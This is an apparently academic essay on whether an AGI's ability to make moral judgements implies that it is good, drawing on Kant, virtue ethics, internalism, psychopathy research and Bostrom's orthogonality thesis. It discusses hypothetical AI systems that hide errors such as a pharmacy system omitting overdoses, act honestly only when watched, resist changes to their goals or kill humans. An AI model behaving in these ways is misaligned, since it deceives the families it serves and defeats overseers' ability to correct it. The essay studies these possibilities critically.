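Kant takes the same view of a man who helps others because he enjoys making them happy. He thinks the man deserves praise and encouragement, but that his help has no moral worth. It would have moral worth if grief destroyed his sympathy and he kept helping out of duty. Many readers find this cold. The philosopher Michael Stocker (1976) imagines a hospital patient who is understandably disappointed to learn that a friend has been visiting only out of duty. Aristotle would share the disappointment, since he says that nobody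 would call a man just if he did not enjoy acting justly.

Barbara Herman (1981) defends Kant better than he defended himself. Suppose that late at night a kind person sees someone struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum, and rushes to help. That person may be a thief. Kindness leads to right action only when the circumstances happen to suit it. Someone who is also committed to doing what is right will stop to ask what is in the package. Kant and Aristotle disagree about which motives make a person good, but both hold that the same outward act can come from a good person or from one who is not.

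### Forgetting the difference between right and wrong

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle is best known for distinguishing knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. In an essay first published in 1958, he asked why nobody ever claims to have forgotten the difference between right and wrong, though people forget dates and their Latin gets rusty. *'An Inculcated Caring'* (2022), a chapter about the essay, explains that Ryle considered moral knowledge a third kind of knowledge. Learning the difference between right and wrong includes learning to care about it, or acquiring "a habit of taking certain sorts of things seriously". Someone who has become less conscientious has therefore become a somewhat different person, while someone whose Latin is rusty has only lost a skill. Aristotle had also noticed this, writing that people can forget what they know merely by reasoning but cannot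 forget practical wisdom.

If Ryle is right, an AGI that knew right from wrong in his sense would already care about the difference, and would be some way towards being good. But then an ethics exam could not show that a system had this knowledge, because a system that did not care could give the same answers. If "moral knowledge" means only what an exam can measure, it does not include caring.

In *Moral Knowledge*, McGrath (2019) argues against Ryle that people can lose moral knowledge in the same ways as other knowledge, including by forgetting it. This seems right about particular conclusions. A member of a hospital's ethics committee might work out whether doctors may ever prescribe placebos and ten years later have forgotten the answer, without having become less conscientious. Ryle's view that moral knowledge can't be forgotten is more convincing about the difference between right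 and wrong in general. So at least some moral knowledge does not depend on caring about morality, and a machine could have a great deal of that kind.

In *Virtues and Vices* (1978), Philippa Foot uses Aristotle's remark about deliberate errors to distinguish virtues from skills. A teacher might misspell a word on the blackboard to show the class a common mistake. If someone accuses her of being unable to spell, she can fully answer the charge by saying "I did it deliberately", but the same reply would not answer an accusation of injustice or cruelty. Foot concludes that a virtue, unlike a skill, is not just a capacity but "must actually engage the will".

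Her test also works for the pharmacy system. Suppose its monthly report omits the overdoses, and engineers find that it left them out on purpose because the company preferred not to disclose them. This would show that the omission was not due to incompetence, but it would hardly reassure the parents.

### Two pharmacists of equal skill

Three conditions of increasing strength are in play. Roughly:

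- **Ability:** if S chose to tell the families, S would succeed.
- **Disposition:** if there were an occasion to tell the families, S would tell them.
- **Virtue:** if there were an occasion to tell the families, S would tell them because they have a claim to know, and would do so from a stable character.

The ability to tell the families can be written as C □→ T and the disposition to tell them as O □→ T, where C is choosing to tell, O is having the occasion to tell, T is telling, and □→ means "if it were the case that ..., it would be the case that ...". Someone who has every occasion to tell them and never chooses to can satisfy C □→ T, but does not satisfy O □→ T. Virtue implies the disposition, and the disposition implies the ability because nobody reliably does what they cannot do, but neither implication holds in reverse.

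The formulas are simplifications. Some people cannot bring themselves to choose, like the man whose agoraphobia kept him from his daughter's wedding, and it is doubtful that they have the ability. Even an honest person lapses occasionally. A person can also have a disposition without showing it. As Aristotle notes, a state of mind can exist in someone who is asleep, and a pharmacist may be honest for years in a pharmacy where nothing goes wrong. But a disposition does rule out a long run of clear occasions on which the person could have acted on it and did not.

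Two pharmacists, Ruth and Martin, trained together and have the same skills, but only Ruth is honest. Both can calculate a child's dose, explain a mistake to a frightened parent and say why the parent has a right to hear about it.

| Occasion | Ruth | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| An exam question about what to tell a family after an overdose | Answers correctly | Answers correctly |
| An overdose that an inspector is about to discover | Tells the family | Tells the family |
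| An overdose that nobody else will notice, when admitting it would cost a promotion | Tells the family | Alters the record |

An employer could not tell them apart with a thousand exam questions, because Martin would do as well as Ruth. An inspector's visit would not help either, because it gives Martin the same self-interested reason to be honest as Kant's shopkeeper. They would act differently only when honesty is against their interests and dishonesty is safe. Martin's skill then makes him more dangerous. Like the arithmetician who can be relied on to get 3 times 700 wrong, he knows exactly which entry would expose him, while a less able cheat might leave it in.

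The table does not prove that Ruth is virtuous. She may tell every family because she believes, wrongly, that the regulator eventually finds out everything. She would then be disposed to tell the truth, at least while she believed this, but she would do it to protect herself. To find out whether that is her motive, an observer would need to know what she would do if she learned that the regulator rarely checks.

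### Whether virtue is a kind of skill

Some philosophers think that this contrast separates skill and virtue too sharply. Aristotle himself says that people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. Julia Annas argues in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011) that learning a virtue is like learning the piano. A beginner copies a teacher, but has to understand what the teacher is doing and try to do it better. An expert responds at once, without working through instructions, but does not play out of mere routine, the way someone drives the same route to work every day. Similarly, honest people quickly see what a new situation calls for and can usually say why.

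This is a good description of how people learn to be honest, but it is less clear that it makes honesty a skill Martin could have. A pianist can stop caring about music and still be an excellent pianist. Annas accepts that virtue is different, because it includes a commitment to goodness and because nobody can give up the project of living a life the way one can give up the piano. Matt Stichter, in *The Skillfulness of Virtue* (2018), relies more on psychological research into expertise and self-regulation. He too accepts that a virtuous person must have the right motives, although one can assess a person's skill without considering motives.

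So when Annas and Stichter call virtue a skill or compare it to one, they already count caring as part of the skill. Their view therefore doesn't show that competence is enough for goodness. If "skill" includes a commitment to good ends, then showing that an AGI has every human skill requires showing that it has that commitment, and the tasks in a test of general intelligence don't show this. If "skill" leaves the commitment out, then Martin has the skill without being committed to good ends.

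People often treat moral skill as a sign of good character because expertise takes years of practice, and people seldom practise for years at something they do not care about. Someone who is exceptionally good at seeing what a grieving family needs has probably cared about grieving families for a long time. There are exceptions, such as the successful fraudster who studies what others need to hear. But the inference does not hold for a language model, because it can learn to describe a family's needs from the writing of people who cared, and may not care itself.

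### Whether anyone has a stable character

All of this assumes that some people have settled dispositions. John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), doubts that many people have the broad dispositions that words like "honest" and "compassionate" suggest. He draws on decades of social psychology experiments. In 1972 Alice Isen and Paula Levin reported that 14 of 16 people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 1 of 25 who had found nothing. At least one later attempt to repeat the experiment found no such effect.

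John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) sent students at a theological seminary, one at a time, past a man who was slumped in a doorway and groaning. Of those who had time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, but only 10 per cent of those who were in a hurry did. Some of the students were on their way to give a talk on the parable of the Good Samaritan, which is about stopping to help an injured stranger. They were probably well aware of their duty to help, but they were not significantly more likely to do so than students who were going to speak on another topic.

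Doris concludes that most people have only narrow traits, such as being honest in exams but not about expenses. One reply is that virtue was always supposed to be rare. Aristotle complained that most people take refuge in theory instead of doing just acts, and compared them to patients who listen carefully to their doctors and then ignore the advice. On this view, the few students who stopped despite being late may be the virtuous ones. The reply is fair, but anyone who accepts it has to give up the everyday assumption that ordinary decent people can be relied on.

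A second reply is statistical. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal, and found that honesty in one kind of situation correlated with honesty in another at only about 0.23. Single actions are a poor measure of anyone, however, just as a single exam question is. If honesty in any two situations correlates at r, then a person's average over k situations correlates with their average over k others at

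kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.23 and k = 20, this comes to about 0.86, which is very high, so children can differ consistently in how honest they are overall. But under the same assumptions, even an endless record correlates with the next single action at no more than √r, or about 0.48. Doris still has a point, because a family waiting for one phone call is relying on a single action.

Gopal Sreenivasan (2002) questions whether the researchers measured honesty at all. One test was whether a child would pocket change left on a table, and another was whether a child would lie to keep a classmate out of trouble. A child may see the change as abandoned and the lie as loyal. If so, behaving differently in the two tests need not show an unstable character. This weakens the evidence from the schoolchildren, but it does little to explain the behavior of the hurried students, who could hardly have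 thought the groaning man was fine.

The experiments suggest that fewer people are good than one might have thought, but goodness is still not an ability. If anything, the results make the distinction between being able to act well and being good more important. The students were generally intelligent, knew what they ought to do and were able to do it, yet most of those in a hurry walked past. If Doris is right, people are normally morally competent but unreliable in their conduct, and an AGI that matched them in every respect would be too.

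### From competence to goodness

An argument from the competence claim to the goodness claim therefore needs a premise about motivation:

1. Any AGI can make moral judgements at least as well as people do.
2. Whatever can make moral judgements that well is disposed to act on them.
3. So any AGI reliably acts well, at least if its judgements are sound.

The idea of an ability does not support the second premise, and Martin is a counterexample to it. A defender of the argument could say that Martin does not really judge that he ought to tell the family, because a sincere judgement would move him to do it. But they would then have to explain the amoralist, who seems to know what is right and is not moved by it. Or they could accept that Martin is possible but argue that something much more intelligent than him would come to want better things. Either claim might be true, but each needs its own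 argument. Without one, the goodness claim does not follow, even if every AGI is an excellent judge.

Competence still matters for goodness, because good intentions are not enough. Aristotle compares a person who has good natural impulses but lacks reason to a strong body that moves without sight and falls heavily. A pharmacy system built to protect children above all else, but unable to tell a serious overdose from a harmless one, could frighten hundreds of families with false alarms and miss a dose that is dangerous for a child with weak kidneys. So a system that fails a good test of moral judgement is not fit to run a pharmacy, whatever its aims.

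A system could pass a test of ethical ability without being good. Kant observes at the start of the *Groundwork* that intelligence, judgement and self-control can all become extremely harmful if the will that uses them is not good, and that a cool head makes a scoundrel far more dangerous. Before relying on a system that had passed, a hospital would also need to know what the system does when it has something to lose by telling the truth and a lie seems unlikely to be discovered.

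## Whether judging something right brings the motive to do it

Martin, the skilled but dishonest pharmacist, hides an overdose, so one may doubt that he really judges he ought to tell the family. Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is necessarily motivated, at least somewhat, to do it. Externalists think a person can make such a judgement and remain unmoved, even if this rarely happens. If internalism is true, any AGI that makes moral judgements has some motive to act on them, so the competence claim supports at least part of the goodness claim.

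Being "somewhat" motivated is a weak requirement, however. The philosopher J. L. Mackie read Plato as holding that anyone who knows the good will pursue it, whatever else they want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), philosophers today reject anything so strong and allow that other desires can outweigh a moral motive. Martin may be somewhat motivated to pick up the phone but want his promotion more. Internalists can therefore accept that he sincerely judges that he ought to tell the family. But then their view does not imply that whoever makes moral judgements is disposed to act on them, and the argument for the goodness claim needed that implication.

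### Belief and desire

One reason to doubt internalism is the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that a belief never motivates anyone without a desire. A patient who believes an antibiotic will cure an infection has no motive to take it unless they also want to be cured.

Humeans argue that beliefs and desires have opposite functions. If a pharmacy has 30 boxes on the shelf but its stock record and order list both list 40, the record is wrong, and somebody should correct it to match the shelf. The order list isn't wrong, and somebody should add boxes to the shelf to match it. Beliefs are like the record and desires are like the order list, so it is hard to see how one state could be both.

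Moral judgements nevertheless seem to be both, as Sparks points out. Someone who judges that the families ought to know is trying to get something right, and is usually also inclined to do something about it. The puzzle takes the form of three claims that conflict if they hold without qualification:

- Moral judgements are beliefs.
- Whoever makes a moral judgement is necessarily motivated by it.
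- Beliefs cannot motivate anyone by themselves.

Noncognitivists deny that moral judgements are beliefs and think they express attitudes instead. Externalists deny that moral judgements necessarily motivate. Finlay (2012) adds in *Metaethics* that other philosophers reject the Humean theory, which holds that beliefs can't motivate without a desire. Some of them think certain beliefs motivate on their own, and others regard moral judgements as a third kind of state with features of both belief and desire.

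A machine might contain such a mixed state. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and many such systems estimate how much reward will follow from each option. Sparks notes that these estimates resemble beliefs because they are predictions, and desires because they guide what the system does. But Sparks doubts that they are moral judgements, because the system cannot question whether the reward is worth pursuing. A Humean could also reply that the estimates guide action only because the designers made the system choose the option with the highest estimate, and that this selection rule functions as the desire.

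### The amoralist

Martin need not be an amoralist, since an amoralist feels no moral pull and Martin may feel one and override it. David Brink uses the amoralist to argue against internalism in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989). People have long asked why they should be moral, and the question seems to make sense even from someone who agrees about what morality requires but does not care. If internalism were true, no such person could exist.

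Brink concludes that whether moral judgements motivate is "a matter of contingent psychological fact", though the fact may lie deep in human nature. If nearly everyone has some sympathy for others, nearly everyone will have some desire to do what they think is right. An AGI need not have that sympathy, so on Brink's account the reliability of people's moral motives is little evidence that a machine's would be reliable.

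Michael Smith replies in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that the amoralist does not really make moral judgements. He builds on R. M. Hare's observation that people sometimes use moral words as if in inverted commas. An unrepentant criminal who hopes for a shorter sentence may tell the judge that what he did was "wrong", meaning only that other people call it wrong. Smith thinks that amoralists may also try to make moral judgements and fail. He compares them to a person blind from birth who uses a device to apply colour words correctly, and argues that using a word reliably does not settle whether someone has mastered it. Semler answers a similar example by saying that the blind person still has the concept of red, and that answer applies here too.

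Smith also argues for a version of internalism. When people change their minds about what is right, their motives usually change too. If a friend convinces a woman who protests outside an abortion clinic that abortion is permissible, one would expect her to stop. Smith argues that externalists can explain this only by supposing that good people have a general desire to do whatever is right. He calls this desire "a fetish or moral vice", because good people care directly about their children or about justice, not merely because it is right to do so.

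Sigrún Svavarsdóttir (1999) answers that the desire to be moral is broad enough to include caring about what is honest, fair and kind, and that a good person need not have it in mind. When such a person judges that a stranger deserves help, it helps produce a desire to help, which can then last on its own. This seems a convincing picture of many decent people. If it is right, engineers who want a good AGI have to give it a desire to be moral as well as the ability to work out what morality requires.

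Svavarsdóttir describes an amoralist, Patrick, in more detail. Virginia, who has taken risks to help a politically persecuted stranger, urges Patrick to help another, which he could do with almost no sacrifice. Patrick agrees that it would be right, says that he can't be bothered, and never shows any regret. An observer might suspect that Patrick is insincere or depressed, but might also conclude that he means what he says and does not care. Svavarsdóttir argues that anyone who wants to rule out this last explanation in advance must give a reason.

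Ordinary usage gives internalists some support. In a study that the philosopher Jesse Prinz cites, people read about a man who smokes marijuana and says it is wrong, but feels no guilt and does not disapprove of others who smoke it. Most concluded that he did not really think it was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this shows at most what ordinary people think. Their opinion is relevant if internalism is a claim about what people mean by "moral judgement", but a majority is not enough to show that the amoralist is impossible.

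### Weaker forms of internalism

Someone with severe depression may sincerely believe that she ought to visit her sick father and yet feel no motive to go. Many internalists therefore hold only that moral judgements necessarily motivate people who are practically rational, or people who are psychologically normal.

Neither condition obviously applies to an AGI. A machine is not a psychologically normal human being. It might be practically rational, but the neuroscientist and philosopher Adina Roskies (2003) points out that if practical rationality means wanting to do what one judges best, the conditional claim is true by definition. One would then have to show that an AGI must be rational in this sense, which is no easier than showing that its judgements must motivate it.

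Other people lose their motive without being ill. Suppose a woman who has worked for 20 years to help the sick and the poor feels that she has done enough. She still judges that she ought to continue, but is no longer motivated to. A version called deferred internalism allows for this case, because it requires only that *related* moral judgements come with a motive, such as the ones she made in the past. On a communal version, a belief counts as moral if beliefs of that kind motivate people in the surrounding community, even if they don't motivate the believer.

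A language model learns its moral vocabulary from people whose moral beliefs motivate them. If that is enough to make it part of their community, then on the communal version it could sincerely judge that the families ought to know without having any motive to tell them.

### From moral truths to a moral superintelligence

Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, considers whether internalism would make a superintelligence good. The argument has three premises:

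1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent can know what they are.
3. Whoever judges an act right is moved to do it.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent agent is moved to act morally.

Häggström, a mathematician, raised this as a possible objection to Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He judged the objections in the paper "far from conclusive". In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he calls the combination of premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical that it holds.

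The first two premises would not be enough without the third, which has to connect what a superintelligence knows with what it wants. Suppose that the true morality is the Ten Commandments, and that a superintelligence wants only to win at the board game Go. It could work out that killing everyone would break a commandment and still have no interest in obeying it.

Each premise has many supporters. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which about 65 per cent of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41 per cent favoured internalism and 45 per cent externalism. If opinions on realism and internalism were independent, about 27 per cent (0.65 × 0.41) would favour both. Dung expects realists to be more inclined than others towards externalism, so the real figure is probably lower.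 The Humean theory helps explain this tendency, since a Humean who thinks moral judgements are beliefs has a reason to deny that they necessarily motivate.

These figures also make the third premise look more popular than it is. In Häggström's 2021 version, the premise is a form of internalism on which an intelligent agent is compelled to *act* on the morality it knows. Most internalists believe only that moral judgements provide some motivation. With that weaker premise, the argument shows that a superintelligence would be at least slightly reluctant to kill people, but it could still kill them to get something it wanted more.

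A moral superintelligence would not necessarily be safe either. Häggström uses Bostrom's example of hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that one ought to produce as much pleasure as possible. If that theory were true, a superintelligence that followed it would want to rearrange matter into whatever yields the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Nobody would survive, because human brains are not very efficient at producing pleasure.

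### A machine that says killing is wrong

Dung grants the strong, unconditional form of internalism, on which anyone who sincerely judges an act right necessarily has some motivation to do it, but still rejects the argument. Dung holds that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not about what moral judgements cause. A winning lottery ticket necessarily matches the numbers drawn, but it has no effect on the draw. Similarly, even if every sincere moral judgement comes with a motive, it does not follow that a machine will acquire the motive by getting better at ethics.

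Dung imagines a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and then, without hesitation, turns all humans into paperclips. Strong internalism implies that this machine has not sincerely judged that killing is wrong, perhaps because it does not mean what it says or lacks the moral concept. But strong internalism does not rule out building such a machine, which would be just as deadly whether or not its judgment was sincere.

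Some opponents of the Humean theory have an answer to Dung. The philosopher John McDowell, for example, thinks that a virtuous person sees a situation more completely than others do, and that seeing it this way is enough to motivate. On such a view, someone who is not moved has failed to understand something. If the failure is cognitive, a superintelligence should not be prone to it, because it is better than people at every cognitive task. This is probably the best defense of Häggström's argument, but it assumes that more intelligence improves the ability to see what matters. The defense is also weaker for an ordinary AGI, which only has to match people, because most people do not see situations as McDowell's virtuous person does.

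Dung's reply creates a problem for internalists who accept the competence claim. Strong internalism is the view that anything that makes moral judgements must have some moral motive. On this view, if an AGI without any moral motive is possible, the competence claim is false, because that AGI would make no moral judgements even if it wrote better advice on medical errors than any ethicist.

The argument from generality rests on treating moral judgement as a cognitive task, and a system with no moral motive could do all the thinking in that task. If a moral judgement also requires a motive, as internalists hold, the argument no longer shows that every AGI makes moral judgements, so internalists can't use it to conclude that every AGI must have a moral motive.

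| View | Could a machine with no moral motive sincerely judge that killing is wrong? |
|---|---|
| Strong internalism | No |
| Internalism conditional on practical rationality | Only if the machine is not practically rational |
| Internalism conditional on normal human psychology | The view does not rule it out |
| Communal internalism | Yes, if the machine belongs to a community that such judgements motivate |
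| Externalism | Yes |

Internalists can make their view easier to accept by distinguishing a moral judgement from a moral verdict, which is a well-reasoned answer to a moral question, whether or not a motive comes with it. They can then accept that an AGI would give verdicts at least as well as people do. Verdicts are enough for an ethics committee that wants a second opinion, but the parents also need the system that decides whether to phone them to be motivated to act on its verdict.

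### Whether psychopaths know right from wrong

Real amoralists would be better evidence than imaginary ones, and externalists often cite psychopaths and people with depression as examples (Bromwich 2013). Clinicians diagnose psychopathy from interviews and records, looking for traits such as dishonesty, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt and empathy. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose 1941 book shaped the modern diagnosis, compared psychopaths to people who are colour-blind. He thought psychopaths could repeat moral words without understanding them. If he was right, they lack moral knowledge and are not amoralists.

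An influential experiment by Robert Blair (1995) seemed to support Cleckley. Even three-year-olds distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. They say that talking in class without raising one's hand would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would still be wrong. Blair tested ten psychopaths and ten other patients in secure psychiatric hospitals. The psychopaths were much less likely to make this distinction, and many philosophers took this to show that psychopaths cannot make real moral judgements. But the psychopaths' mistake was to treat conventional rules as moral, and Blair himself suggested that men hoping for release might have wanted to show how seriously they took rules.

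Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, reduced the incentive to give such answers by telling 109 prisoners that half of the wrongs they were sorting belonged in each of the two categories, so nobody could look good by calling everything moral. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. *Psychopaths and blame* objects that knowing the proportions made the task easier. It adds that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in the answers, and that prisoners with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy did worse. Some prisoners may have worked out how other people use the word "moral" without seeing the difference for themselves.

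The study closest to the philosophers' amoralist is by Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010). They gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. All three groups were more willing to cause harm at a distance, for example by flipping a switch, than by physical contact, with no significant difference between them.

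The title claims more than these results support. With groups of 14 and 35, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is large, about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so the psychopaths could have differed noticeably without the study showing it. The men also answered "Would you?", which is a question about what they would do rather than what is right. A separate stress test suggested that the psychopaths had flatter emotional reactions, but the study did not measure whether they cared about their answers. Their crimes do not show that they had no moral motive, because they could have committed the same crimes with a weak moral motive that other motives always outweighed.

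In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) asked 102 students whether an act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, but no more likely to call this acceptable. This is roughly what we would expect if the traits weaken the link between judgement and choice. But few of these students are likely to have been psychopaths, and the study recorded only what they said they would do.

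*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found that psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual choices in moral dilemmas and at 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that psychopathy accounted for, about 2.6 per cent and about 1 per cent. Even the larger figure may overstate any lack of moral knowledge, because the "unusual" choice was to sacrifice one person to save several, which utilitarian philosophers often defend.

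Newer work makes it harder to say that psychopaths judge exactly as other people do. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) found that psychopathy affected judgements about causing emotional distress, a kind of harm that standard dilemmas hardly test. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) found that different components of psychopathy affected moral decisions in opposite ways, so a total score can hide their effects. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, covers studies that vary whether a moral rule forbids or demands an act and whether the act does more good than harm. In these studies, people with higher psychopathy scores consistently gave moral rules less weight.

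A person can know a moral rule but give it less weight than others do. In *Relations among psychopathy, moral competence, and moral intuitions*, Gay, Vitacco and colleagues studied 121 students and 205 other adults. Those with more psychopathic traits were less concerned about harm and fairness but could still tell moral decisions from immoral ones. Brain scans have not settled the matter either. In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris describes two reviews of imaging studies that had 16 publications in common. One found reduced activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and the other did not.

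On balance, the evidence counts against Cleckley's comparison with colour-blindness, since psychopaths seem to know most of what other people know about right and wrong. It gives weaker support to the claim that they have this knowledge but no motive at all to act on it. It does not refute internalism, because Smith can accept that psychopaths give the usual answers but deny that these are sincere moral judgements, and a questionnaire cannot settle whether they are.

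### Losing the motive after a brain injury

Roskies thinks that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, are better counterexamples than psychopaths. Many of them do well on tests of intelligence and moral reasoning but often fail to act on what they say is right. Their skin also doesn't become more conductive, as it normally would, when they see emotionally charged pictures, and Roskies takes this as a sign that they have no motivation. Patients injured as adults learned moral words in the ordinary way, so it is harder to argue that they never understood them.

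Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine reply that these patients may in fact be motivated, or may now use moral words only in inverted commas. The lack of a skin response to a picture is weak evidence that someone has no motive to keep a promise. Deferred internalists could also accept that the patients are sincere, because the patients' earlier moral judgements came with motives.

The patients' conduct is ambiguous too. People injured early in life may become violent, but those injured as adults generally do not. The adults may still have some moral motive, or they may be following habits they formed when they cared about doing right. If habit explains their conduct, training might likewise give a machine good habits without any concern for what is right, and those habits might fail in situations unlike those in its training.

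## Whether intelligence limits what an agent will want

Even if moral judgements motivate an agent weakly or not at all, intelligence could still limit what it wants. A very intelligent system might reconsider its goals and drop the foolish ones, or it might be unable to learn enough about the world without coming to care about people. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that intelligence sets hardly any such limit.

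### The orthogonality thesis

According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent with any level of intelligence can have any final goal. Intelligence and final goals are compared to the orthogonal axes of a graph, which are at right angles, so a point's position along one doesn't limit its position along the other. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike an instrumental goal, which it wants as a means to something else. Bostrom thinks that a brilliant machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on an island, calculating the digits of pi or making as many paperclips as possible.

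Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A person planning a surprise party and a burglar both need this skill to work out when a house will be empty.

The thesis is therefore about skill at planning, not rationality in any richer sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could be an excellent planner either way. Bostrom also allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them. This is compatible with the thesis, because a superb planner might lack whatever else it takes to grasp them.

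The words "more or less" in the thesis allow for a few exceptions, but these have nothing to do with ethics. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent machine that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The Humean theory of motivation supports the orthogonality thesis. If beliefs never motivate without a desire, a system will not acquire new final goals just by learning more. But Bostrom does not rely on the theory. He argues that even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire could override them, or an intelligent system might never form those beliefs. The system might also work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires. The point about overriding desires is probably the most convincing, because stronger desires often override people's moral motives.

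### What it takes to refute the goodness claim

The goodness claim is false if there could be even one AGI that is not good. The orthogonality thesis implies that such an AGI is possible, but it is stronger than necessary, because it covers nearly every goal and one bad goal is enough to disprove the goodness claim. Proof that no superintelligence could care only about paperclips would refute part of Bostrom's thesis, but the goodness claim could still be false, because a superintelligence might want power or revenge.

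A digital copy of a human brain could be a counterexample to the goodness claim for an AGI that merely matches human intelligence. Bostrom notes that such a copy might inherit the person's motives, though the copying could also corrupt them. A faithful copy of Martin, the skilled and dishonest pharmacist, would have his general intelligence and presumably his dishonesty. Anyone who thinks engineers could make such a copy, and that it would count as an AGI, should reject the goodness claim. Arguments that intelligence limits goals are more promising when they are about systems far more intelligent than any person.

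They are also more promising as arguments for the weaker view that highly capable systems will usually be good. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with that view, because a highly capable system with bad goals could be possible but unlikely. Bostrom says that the thesis concerns what is possible and does not imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy. He separately guesses that it would probably be easier to build a machine that cares only about the digits of pi than one with human values. Whether he is right depends on how engineers will build such machines, which nobody can learn by analysing the concept of intelligence.

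### Why a paperclip maximizer would keep its goal

Suppose an AI system cares only about how many paperclips it will make. It runs a factory that can produce a million a year for ten more years. Somebody urges it to care about preserving ecosystems instead, a goal change Häggström also uses as an example. If it agreed, it would finish the current order of 200,000 paperclips and then return the factory's land to forest.

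| Option | Paperclips made | Hectares of forest restored |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 10,000,000 | 0 |
| Change to the ecosystem goal | 200,000 | 50 |

The system may know everything in this table, and may correctly predict that most people would want it to change. But it is still a paperclip maximizer while it is deciding, so it looks only at the paperclips. If U is the number of paperclips, it will change its goal only if

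E[U | change] > E[U | keep]

where E means the expected value. Here 200,000 is less than 10,000,000, so the system keeps its goal. The forest would count in favour of changing only if the system already cared about forests. A mother might refuse a pill that would make her happier but stop her loving her children for much the same reason, because she judges the offer by what she loves now.

Bostrom calls this reluctance goal-content integrity and expects it in agents with very different final goals. But an agent may sometimes have reason to change its goals. If others can inspect its goals and will deal only with partners who value keeping their promises, it may do best by adopting that value. An agent that already wants to become compassionate may also change its goals to do so. And an agent might delete part of a complicated goal if storing that part takes more resources than it is ever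 likely to be worth.

Häggström imagines a more dramatic exception. A far more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Suppose the maximizer thinks there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the captor means this, and that otherwise the figures in the table apply. Obeying then gives it about 10¹⁷ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹¹ expected paperclips, ten thousand times as many as refusing, so it rewrites its goal, and would do so even if the chance were one in a billion.

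So intelligent agents can have good reasons to change their final goals, but these reasons don't always lead towards morality. If the captor had demanded that the maximizer devote itself to cruelty, the maximizer would have had the same reason to obey.

### Reflecting on goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that an agent like this has only one kind of intelligence. They examine an argument that AI could wipe out humanity, which has two premises:

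1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises but deny that they can be combined, because each relies on a different kind of intelligence. People who worry about losing control of a superintelligence imagine a greater degree of our own general intelligence. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which finds the means to a goal that someone else has set. People can also question their goals, so someone brought up to maximize paperclips could decide that the goal was silly.

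They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep reconsidering which battles are worth fighting. A chess program resembles the soldier. It plays better than any human but threatens nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider actions outside the game, such as protecting its electricity supply or bribing its opponent.

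Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who fear such a machine expect it to realize that it cannot win if someone turns it off, but not that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon ask why its thinking would stop at the first thought, since that limit seems arbitrary.

Häggström replies that being able to consider a thought differs from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider anything that people can. But if "important" means "important for winning at Go", nothing is more important than winning, and a more intelligent machine is less likely to believe otherwise because that belief would be false. If "important" refers to some standard outside the machine's goals, the machine may well conclude that other things are more important and still not care.

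The more persuasive part of this reply assumes a standard outside the machine's goals. When two people disagree about whether a career matters more than a friendship, they are not each reporting their own goals, so it would be odd if the machine could use the word "matters" only to report its own. But once the machine understands the word as people do, it faces the same choice as the paperclip maximizer. Dung similarly argues that a superintelligence might be fully able to reconsider its goals and have no motive to change them.

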